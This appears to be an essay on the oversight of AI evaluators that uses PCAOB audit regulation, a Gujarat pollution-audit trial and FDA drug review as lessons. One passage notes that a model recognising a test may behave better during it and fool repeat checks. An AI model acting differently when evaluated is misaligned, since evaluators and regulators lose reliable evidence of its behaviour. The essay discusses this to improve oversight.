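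Vanberg's mechanism would work differently on companies too. A government that defies a popular court can lose an election, whereas a developer that defies a regulator risks losing customers and investors, and perhaps facing a stricter law. A company with a much better model than its competitors may decide it can withstand those consequences. A regulator with enforcement power can then impose a fine and ask the courts to uphold it, but this works only as long as companies obey the courts.

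## Arthur Andersen and the US regulator of auditors

Private AI evaluators need access, and sometimes money, from the companies they check. Company auditors have worked with this conflict of interest for generations, and in 2002 the United States put them under a public regulator. Their history helps show what could happen to AI evaluators paid by the companies they check, and whether a regulator with the power to punish them could restore trust in them.

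A company's managers write its accounts and have reasons to make them look good. An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines some of the evidence behind the accounts, such as contracts and bank balances, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The company pays for that opinion, but investors and lenders rely on it. They can't easily tell a careful audit from a careless one, because both usually end in much the same short statement. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) calls auditing a "credence good" for this reason, a service whose quality the people relying on it have to take on faith.

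### Andersen's failure at Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 staff. It audited Enron, a Houston energy company that hid debts and inflated profits through partnerships, some run by Enron's own finance chief. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

Andersen knew Enron was a risky client. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to drop the company and decided not to. An email about the meeting mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

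In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen staff had meanwhile shredded large numbers of Enron documents, even after learning that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, was asking questions. The Justice Department indicted the whole firm for obstruction of justice in March 2002. Many clients left before the trial, a jury convicted Andersen in June, and the firm stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

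The criminal case was about shredding documents, so it never settled whether the consulting fees had corrupted the audit. The audit fee alone was large enough to make a partner reluctant to lose Enron as a client, and consulting probably made that conflict of interest worse.

Andersen's collapse also left investors with less choice. The four remaining large firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market, according to George Kramer, a former lawyer at the audit regulator, in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). A regulator could hardly risk destroying another of them. AI evaluation also has few experienced organisations, so a regulator of evaluators would need penalties well short of closing one down.

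### What Congress changed

Before 2002, American auditors checked each other through peer reviews, which the profession paid for. Even the largest firms had a review only once every three years. Around New Year 2002, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte had reviewed it and found its quality controls sound.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stops auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running internal audits. Auditors can still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it. This committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, now hires the auditor and sets its fee. The partner in charge of the audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

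However, companies still pay their own auditors. Congress did not require a third party to assign and pay auditors, an arrangement that researchers later tested on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Legally it is a private non-profit corporation, but it writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing public companies. Each year it inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years.

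A compulsory fee provides most of the PCAOB's money. For 2026 the fee raises $280.3 million from public companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*. No company can stop paying because it dislikes an inspection. But the SEC appoints and removes the board's members and approves its standards and budget, according to Ho's *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*. The design therefore shields the board's income much better against the firms it inspects than against the politicians who choose the SEC's leaders.

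The regulator's inspectors read a selection of each firm's audits. If they decide the firm approved one without enough evidence, and its reply doesn't satisfy them, the regulator publishes the finding in a report that does not name the client. The firm must then do more work on that audit and improve later ones. The regulator keeps criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. AI evaluators could copy this rule. It gives firms a reason to fix problems rather than argue about them, but it also keeps investors from learning about problems while they still exist.

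### Did investors believe the accounts more?

The best evidence that the new system restored credibility comes from share prices. When a company's profit differs from what analysts forecast, its share price moves. Gipper and colleagues reasoned that investors who trust the accounts will react more strongly to a surprise of a given size, whether it is good or bad. They measured this with the earnings response coefficient:

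*earnings response coefficient = share price change (%) ÷ earnings surprise (as % of share price)*

The price change covers three days around the announcement, and the calculation subtracts the movement of the market as a whole.

The PCAOB began inspecting different auditors at different times, which made a comparison possible. In 2003 it carried out limited inspections of the four biggest firms. Full inspections of the large firms began in 2004, and it took three years to get round the small ones. For large auditors, the study compared American companies with foreign companies that were listed in the United States but whose auditors the board was not yet inspecting:

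*effect = (change in response for companies with inspected auditors) − (change for companies with uninspected auditors)*

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in the mood of American stock market investors. The two groups contained 4,289 and 579 companies.

An earnings surprise worth 1% of the share price moved the price by about 3.7% before the inspections and about 4.4% afterwards, an increase of nearly a fifth. The effect was weak after the limited inspections and clearer after the full ones.

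For small auditors, the study compared American companies whose auditor had already had its first inspection with those whose auditor was still waiting for one. This avoids relying on foreign companies, which may differ in other ways. The response rose by about 28%, although the sample was much smaller, at 1,338 annual observations.

The increase was not largest among Andersen's former clients, where it should have been if companies had reported more carefully after Enron with or without a regulator. It was also at least as large among companies exempt from the Act's new requirement for auditors to check internal controls, which suggests that requirement was not the cause. Trading around the publication of annual reports also rose by nearly 15%, which is consistent with investors taking the reports more seriously.

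Gipper and colleagues acknowledge that they measured investors' perceptions for about two years, could not completely rule out other parts of the Act as a cause, and did not count the costs. They also compared public oversight with the old peer reviews, so a much better version of self-regulation might have worked too. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an economic adviser to it, but their data were public, and the 2020 journal version, *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, reached the same conclusion.

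The study's most important limit for AI is that it can't separate the effect of inspections from that of new standards or the threat of punishment. It supports giving a public body the powers to inspect, set standards and punish together, but doesn't show how much credibility an AI inspectorate would gain from inspecting without the power to fine.

### The leak to KPMG

The PCAOB's inspections work partly because audit firms don't know which audits it will choose. In 2015 a PCAOB inspector named Brian Sweet took a job at KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, and brought confidential information about which of the firm's audits the PCAOB planned to examine. Over the next two years, a PCAOB employee who also hoped to work at KPMG provided more lists. KPMG staff used the information to review some of the audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

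KPMG discovered the leak internally in 2017, reported it to the regulators and dismissed several senior partners. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams.

A compulsory fee could not prevent this, because KPMG's influence over the inspectors came from the prospect of a job there. The same could easily happen in AI, where developers can pay far more than a government testing institute. The case strengthens the argument for the waiting periods that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, and for changing the tests whenever an evaluator leaves to join a developer.

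### Too harsh or too lenient

Auditors have long complained that inspections add paperwork without improving audits. Other critics found the board too timid. In 2010 the journalist David Hilzenrath described it as slow, secretive and weak, much like the system it had replaced.

Complaints that the PCAOB was too severe grew under Erica Williams, who became chair in 2022. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB welcomes new chair, board members amid historic pay cuts* describes the previous leaders' rulemaking and enforcement as ambitious and "sometimes aggressive". In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member also attacked the former chair's "radical standard setting agenda" and said the enforcement programme had wasted staff time.

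Inspection results give some support to a strict approach. In both 2022 and 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined. These deficiencies mean the auditor signed without enough evidence, which is worrying even if the accounts turn out to be right. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At EY, it fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

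Kramer doubts that audits improved so quickly. He calculates that the Big Four's latest drop had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being random, and that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's drop but did not publish one for the latest drop.

Kramer also finds the dates of the reports odd. In 2025 all four had the same date, but in 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft finding with the board, and can later ask the SEC to review the final report. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board to remove some findings. The board's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and neither the board nor the SEC has said whether they stayed out of decisions about EY.

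Kramer admits that this is speculation. Firms may have improved, or inspectors may have chosen different audits or applied a more reasonable threshold. The inspections also took place before the new board arrived in 2026, so any softening by that board must have come when it reviewed the findings. The law keeps firms' challenges confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the industry has improved or the regulator has weakened. Congress and the audit committees of the firms' clients could ask to see the draft reports.

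An AI oversight body should expect the same suspicion if its findings suddenly become more lenient after a change of leadership. It could respond by publishing how many draft findings companies challenged, how many it withdrew and why, without revealing trade secrets.

### The attempt to abolish the board

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC and end the compulsory fee. The House Financial Services Committee approved the plan 30 to 22, according to CFO Dive. Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff preparing in case PCAOB is eliminated* reports that the full House passed it in May as part of a large budget bill, and that a Senate committee produced similar text in June. But the Senate removed the provision before the bill became law.

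A merger would have had some logic, since the SEC already shares responsibility for punishing auditors, but the practical objections were strong. Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger* lists several, including that experienced inspectors probably wouldn't accept the SEC's lower pay and that rebuilding the inspection programme would take years. A 2022 agreement with China also lets PCAOB employees, but not US government employees, inspect audit firms there. This is a useful precedent for AI, because a country that would not admit another government's officials to its laboratories might accept staff from a body at arm's length from that government.

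### New leaders and a smaller budget

Only Congress could abolish the PCAOB, but the SEC could change its direction alone because it can dismiss board members without giving a reason. SEC chair Paul Atkins pushed Williams out in July 2025. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* that on 30 January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members, led by Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner. They replaced everyone except George Botic, who had been acting chair. Two of the departing members had terms running until October 2026 and October 2027, according to CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026).

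The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%. Their pay had been very high for public officials and is still more than $300,000. But Atkins also described the budget as "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026), so saving money was not the only purpose. Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'* reports that the cuts took $6 million from inspections and $4 million from enforcement.

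Enforcement had already fallen in 2025, when the board brought 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51, and its fines halved to around $17.6 million. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board completed most of those cases before Williams left, so the slowdown after July was sharper than the annual figures show.

The new board has since moved to loosen some of its supervision. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement for the largest auditors to have an outside expert assess their quality controls. In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). Logothetis also wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments when deciding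 where to look. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he told an advisory group this could allow more inspections. Using the assessments may well point inspectors to risky audits, but it would also give the firms some influence over what the inspectors see.

Some evidence points away from leniency. In November the board set up five specialist units in its enforcement division (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). The same month it adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 that focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes financial damage. Its proposed 2027 budget of $350 million was about 12% below the 2025 level and, as of 23 November, still needed the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

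The PCAOB therefore remains a separate body with its legal powers and compulsory fee intact, but its leaders were chosen by an SEC that wanted it to do less. Researchers could use Gipper and colleagues' method to check whether investors mind. If investors think the board has become less strict, share prices should react less to the same earnings news.

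## An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, comes much closer than Andersen's history to settling whether auditors report differently once the companies they check no longer pick and pay them. Nobody can rerun Enron's audits with an auditor that had no fee to lose. In the trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how some factories got their auditors. The auditors became much more truthful, and the worst polluters then reduced their pollution.

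### Audits that nobody believed

Gujarat's audit rule grew out of a 1995 lawsuit by farmers against the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), an account by one of the trial's funders. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

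The court added safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. A factory that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

However, the factories still chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The pollution board considered the reports too unreliable to use. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the board ignored them, but lost. Certification did not make these auditors reliable, and the same could happen with AI verifiers under California's optional scheme.

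### How the trial worked

The trial covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. Assignment. The researchers picked an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
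2. Central pay. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a pool of money that the researchers had raised, which was enough to cover a real audit and a small profit.
3. Back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.
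4. Pay for accuracy. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by comparing each reading with its back-check:

*score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings*

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on the same scale. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly would score zero.

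Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at factories under the old rules. The researchers wanted to compare ordinary auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys. They did not give the back-check results to the pollution board or use them to set anyone's pay.

### What the bunching reveals

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Suppose there were 100 factories under the old rules, with readings in the same proportions as in the trial:

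| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 75% of the limit (under 112.5 mg) | 20 | 22 |
| 75% to 100% of the limit (112.5 to 150 mg) | 73 | 19 |
| Over the limit | 7 | 59 |

The auditors reported 73 factories just below the limit, but the back-checks found only 19 in that narrow band. Nearly all the missing factories were over the limit. The auditors had evidently made up many of their readings, choosing numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Factories might also cluster just below a limit because cleaning smoke costs money and they do only enough to pass, or because the government set the limit at a level that most already met. But in either case the back-checks should have found most of the factories in the same band.

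Advance notice of the audits probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Some factories may have run their filters properly for the day because they knew the audit date. But factories under the new rules also knew their dates, and their auditors reported far more violations.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some falsification continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

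### The same auditors behaved differently

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. So the trial did more than replace dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues also compared each firm's readings with back-checks. They had much less data for this comparison, and the difference between the two groups of factories was about as large but no longer statistically significant.

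The Gujarat result suggests that whether a developer can drop an AI evaluator after a bad report may matter more than who the evaluator's friends and funders are, which critics pay a lot of attention to. The comparison is limited because many of Gujarat's auditors were selling a certificate, and nobody has shown that METR or its peers invent results.

### What the threat of closure contributed

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also increased the estimated drop, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. *Strengthening third-party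 audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network J-PAL, gives a fall of 28% for air and water pollutants together, which does not show how uneven the results were.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which cut their pollution but often stayed over the limit.

The likely reason is how the pollution board punished violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A factory far over the limit therefore had much more to fear from an honest audit. The trial did not vary the penalties, so this is an inference, but it fits the pattern well.

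These penalties could make a factory act. The supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a later paper by the same team, describes a case from the board's files in which a factory did nothing after an inspection in September 2008. The board ordered it to close in January 2009, and 16 days later it had installed new equipment. The board found the equipment inadequate and ordered another closure in May. The factory then changed its production process, and the board let it reopen in June. By contrast, a letter reminding factories of their legal obligations had no significant effect on pollution.

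Gujarat's auditors had no power to punish factories, but their reports could help get one closed. They still became more honest, because the new rules stopped factories from replacing their auditors or withholding their fees. This is good evidence for keeping an AI verifier separate from the body that punishes developers, provided developers can't retaliate against the verifier either.

### Why the parts can't be separated

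Every factory under the new rules got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. There were too few factories to test each part alone. Some parts would probably not have worked alone anyway:

- Without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract more clients, even if the fee came from a central pool.
- Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and a bribe from the factory as well.
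- Without adequate pay, a randomly assigned auditor might still skip the measurements.

The experiment provides some evidence on individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution jumped at factories under these rules at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, and not at the other factories. But the researchers introduced the bonus for the whole group at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules after a recent back-check there.

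People who want to copy the reform for AI should be wary of adopting only its easiest part. Pooled funding alone, for example, would not stop a developer from picking a lenient evaluator.

### Why extra inspections did little

At about the same time, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether a regulator could avoid the problem of auditors by sending its own inspectors more often (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the rate of inspection at half of 960 factories in Gujarat, including the 473 in the audit trial, and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly.

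The main problem seems to have been which factories the inspectors visited. When the board chose, it inspected half the factories less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer of the extreme violators that the board was most likely to punish. Using a mathematical model based on the trial, the researchers estimated that inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Officials who decided on penalties did not know which factories were in the trial, so they could not have deliberately gone easier on them.

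The two trials therefore support choosing the auditor at random but letting the regulator use its judgement about where to inspect. To show that its choice of targets was not political, an AI regulator could publish its criteria and make a small share of its checks random, so that outsiders could see whether it was missing serious problems elsewhere.

Duflo and colleagues also found that the board was good at choosing targets but had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. More honest audits are one way to improve that information.

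### What became of the reform

In 2012, the pollution board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks. Because the High Court had created the audit system, it had to agree to the changes, and they took effect only in 2015. J-PAL explains that software now assigns auditors across the state, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can choose who checks a particular factory.

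The back-checks did not last. As of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie thinks a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle. Officials could still look for readings bunched below the limit, but they would need new measurements to prove that an auditor had made up those readings.

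Supervision of the auditors remained weak in other ways. In a review that includes government replies from January 2022, India's national auditor, the CAG, concluded that the High Court's orders "were not being followed prudently". In the cases it checked, auditors had measured noise only during the day, and the pollution board had not raised such failings with them.

The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered Gujarat's model but kept letting factories certify their own compliance. They had no system of outside auditors and no court order pushing them to create one. In August 2025 the national Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change issued the *Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), which provide for certifying and registering auditors. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service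 exam candidates, lists random assignment among the main features. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique in Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could still damage the auditors' credibility.

### Where smoke is easier to measure than AI safety

Particulates have a numerical limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second team can repeat a reading ten days later and see whether the first was roughly right. Some AI tests could be checked in the same way. A second evaluator could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, with the same tools and settings, if the developer kept that version available. Evaluators could also recheck company records, for example to see whether a monitoring system was switched on.

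Back-checks would work less well for questions that depend on judgement. If a second evaluator disagreed with METR's estimate of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, the disagreement would not show that METR had been careless or dishonest. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky here, because without a true answer to check their estimates against, the bonus would reward them for agreeing with each other.

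AI models also create a problem that a surprise visit can't solve. An unannounced back-check will catch a factory that runs its filters only on audit day. But a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it might recognise the second test too, and both evaluators would then get the same misleadingly reassuring result.

The AI industry's small size is another difficulty. Bunching is visible only across many readings, and there are few frontier developers. The Gujarat trial had 34 to 42 audit firms, and the colleges that back-checked the factories never served as their auditors. AI has far fewer experienced evaluators, and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

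Illinois could still try much of this when its compulsory audits begin in 2028. The state could assign each developer an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms without conflicts of interest, set the auditor's fee, and pay another evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. Gujarat dropped the repeat checks when it expanded its reform, so Illinois should write them into the rules and fund them from the start.

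## How the US drug regulator won trust and where it lost some

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who measured pollution and left punishment to the state, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both judges the evidence about a new drug and decides whether the company may sell it. The FDA was one of the most respected federal agencies for much of the twentieth century, so its history helps show whether the power to keep products off the market can itself build trust in a regulator.

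### The approval gate

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in animals, asks the FDA for permission to try it in people, and then usually runs three rounds of trials, each larger than the last. FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians check the results and often reanalyse the raw data. In difficult cases the agency may ask a committee of outside experts to vote, though it doesn't have to follow their advice. If the evidence is too weak, the drug stays off the market.

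A company has to prove to the FDA that its drug is safe and works before selling it, whereas most regulators have to prove that a product is harmful before they can act. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the technology industry, calls this control over the market the FDA's "big stick". It contrasts the FDA with agencies whose fines the largest technology companies can treat as a routine expense.

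The FDA's review of new drugs was much weaker in 1960. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. That September, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept sending the application back, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company complained to her superiors. Reports of nerve damage in British patients led Kelsey to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, though she did not yet know that it caused birth defects.

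In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had few cases, mostly because Kelsey had withheld approval. Newspapers called her a heroine, President Kennedy gave her a medal, and in October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies, and could no longer sell it just because the FDA had failed to object in time.

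The new requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Congress gave the FDA more power largely because the agency had used its existing power well.

### A reputation with several audiences

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter based his theory of the FDA's authority on episodes like this one. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency's strength comes less from its statutes than from what other people believe about it. He divides an agency's reputation into four parts: whether it gets results, has good motives, is technically skilled and follows proper procedure. The people judging the FDA include drug companies, doctors, scientists, patients, journalists, judges and members of Congress, and they care about different parts.

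A strong reputation lets the FDA influence companies, doctors and other countries without giving orders. A company may abandon a weak drug before applying because it expects the reviewers to find the problem. Doctors prescribe drugs they have never studied themselves because they trust the FDA's review, and other countries have copied its system of trials.

A decision that pleases one audience can alienate another. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, while other critics thought the agency already approved drugs too readily. An agency that wants to protect its reputation may also be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug are much easier to identify than the people who died waiting for a good one. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half,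 though economists still argue about how much of that drop the law caused.

### Who pays for the reviews

The FDA responded to complaints about delay by promising faster decisions in return for fees from drug companies, which the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 allowed it to charge. By 2008 it was aiming to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

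Fees now pay most of the cost of drug reviews. In fiscal 2026, they supply about 52% of the agency's total funding and about 73% of its funding for human drugs, according to the budget table in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). They pay 77% of the cost of reviewing prescription drug applications, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

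Despite these figures, a company cannot buy a favourable review in any simple way. The FDA pools the fees, and a formula sets the total it aims to collect. About 80% of that total comes from annual charges on drugs already on the market and 20% from new applications. Approving one more drug would therefore add little to the agency's income and would mainly spread the same total over more products. Congress also makes the FDA spend a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on reviews, so that fees can't replace public funding altogether.

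The industry has more influence over the terms of the whole system. Unlike the fee that funds America's audit regulator, the drug fee lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. The FDA negotiates each new agreement with the companies that will pay. The current authority expires in September 2027, and Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, reports that the next agreement took 127 negotiating sessions. Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of meetings. At the seventh, which the FDA (2026) scheduled for half an hour, officials told them that the talks with industry were over.

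### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

The best-known evidence that the fee agreements did harm concerns deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline, much as pollution readings in Gujarat bunched just below the legal limit. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time:

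| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs have such serious problems. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Another objection is that difficult drugs may take longer to review and be riskier anyway. But the most difficult applications should often miss the deadline, and the study counted those in the comparison group. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012, and their evidence from advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

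Even if the effect is real, deadlines may still save lives. In another 2008 study, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access under the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most about 56,000 years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. Carpenter's finding also doesn't show that fees bias reviewers, because a regulator funded entirely by taxes could face the same rush if Congress gave it the same deadlines.

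### Aduhelm

In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, against the advice of its own experts. Biogen had run two trials of the same design and stopped both early in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. When Biogen analysed the full data, the drug appeared to slow patients' decline in one trial but not the other.

When the FDA's outside advisers met in November 2020, ten voted that the favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, one was uncertain, and none voted in favour, according to an FDA memo. The advisers were more positive about the drug's effect on the biology of the disease. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that five thought the evidence for this effect was strong and six were uncertain. Several also felt that the FDA, as well as Biogen, was pushing the favourable trial.

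The following June the FDA approved the drug on a different basis. Aduhelm removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA decided that this was reasonably likely to help patients. A procedure called accelerated approval allows this for serious diseases, provided the company runs another trial afterwards. But an FDA official had told the advisers at their meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, so they never voted on the basis for the approval. Three of the advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

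Two House committees investigated for 18 months and published *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022). According to *Congressional Report Exposes Flaws in Alzheimer's Drug Approval, Demands Reform*, they counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year, and FDA staff had not properly documented all of the meetings. Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) reports that the FDA and Biogen worked together on the briefing document for the agency's advisers, which did not adequately reflect disagreement inside the FDA. The agency had also considered the drug under the ordinary approval procedure for nine months before abruptly switching to another.

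The FDA replied that its officials had acted appropriately and that it was already carrying out the recommendations, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). But its internal review had found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". The health department's inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and in January 2025 raised concerns about three, including Aduhelm.

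The closeness seems to have come from months of joint work on a problem both sides badly wanted to solve, with patient groups urging them on. None of this shows that user fees bought the approval. Similar closeness should worry AI evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, because refusing the company's money would not prevent it. They could at least write their reports without the company's help and keep a record of every meeting.

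According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*, insurers, including Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, then refused to cover the drug despite the FDA's approval. Biogen gave up on it in 2024. The public seems to have minded less. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), between 71% and 77% of Americans had confidence in the main federal health agencies in 2021, and the range was almost the same in 2024, although the 2021 question was about Covid-19.

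### Political control since 2025

Confidence in the FDA fell after President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary. The agency's leadership changed repeatedly. Peter Marks, who ran its vaccine division, resigned under pressure in March 2025, and his successor, Vinay Prasad, resigned a year later. The commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026 after scientific disputes, firings and leaks. Trump nominated a White House official, Heidi Overton, to replace him but withdrew her name in November when Republican senators wavered.

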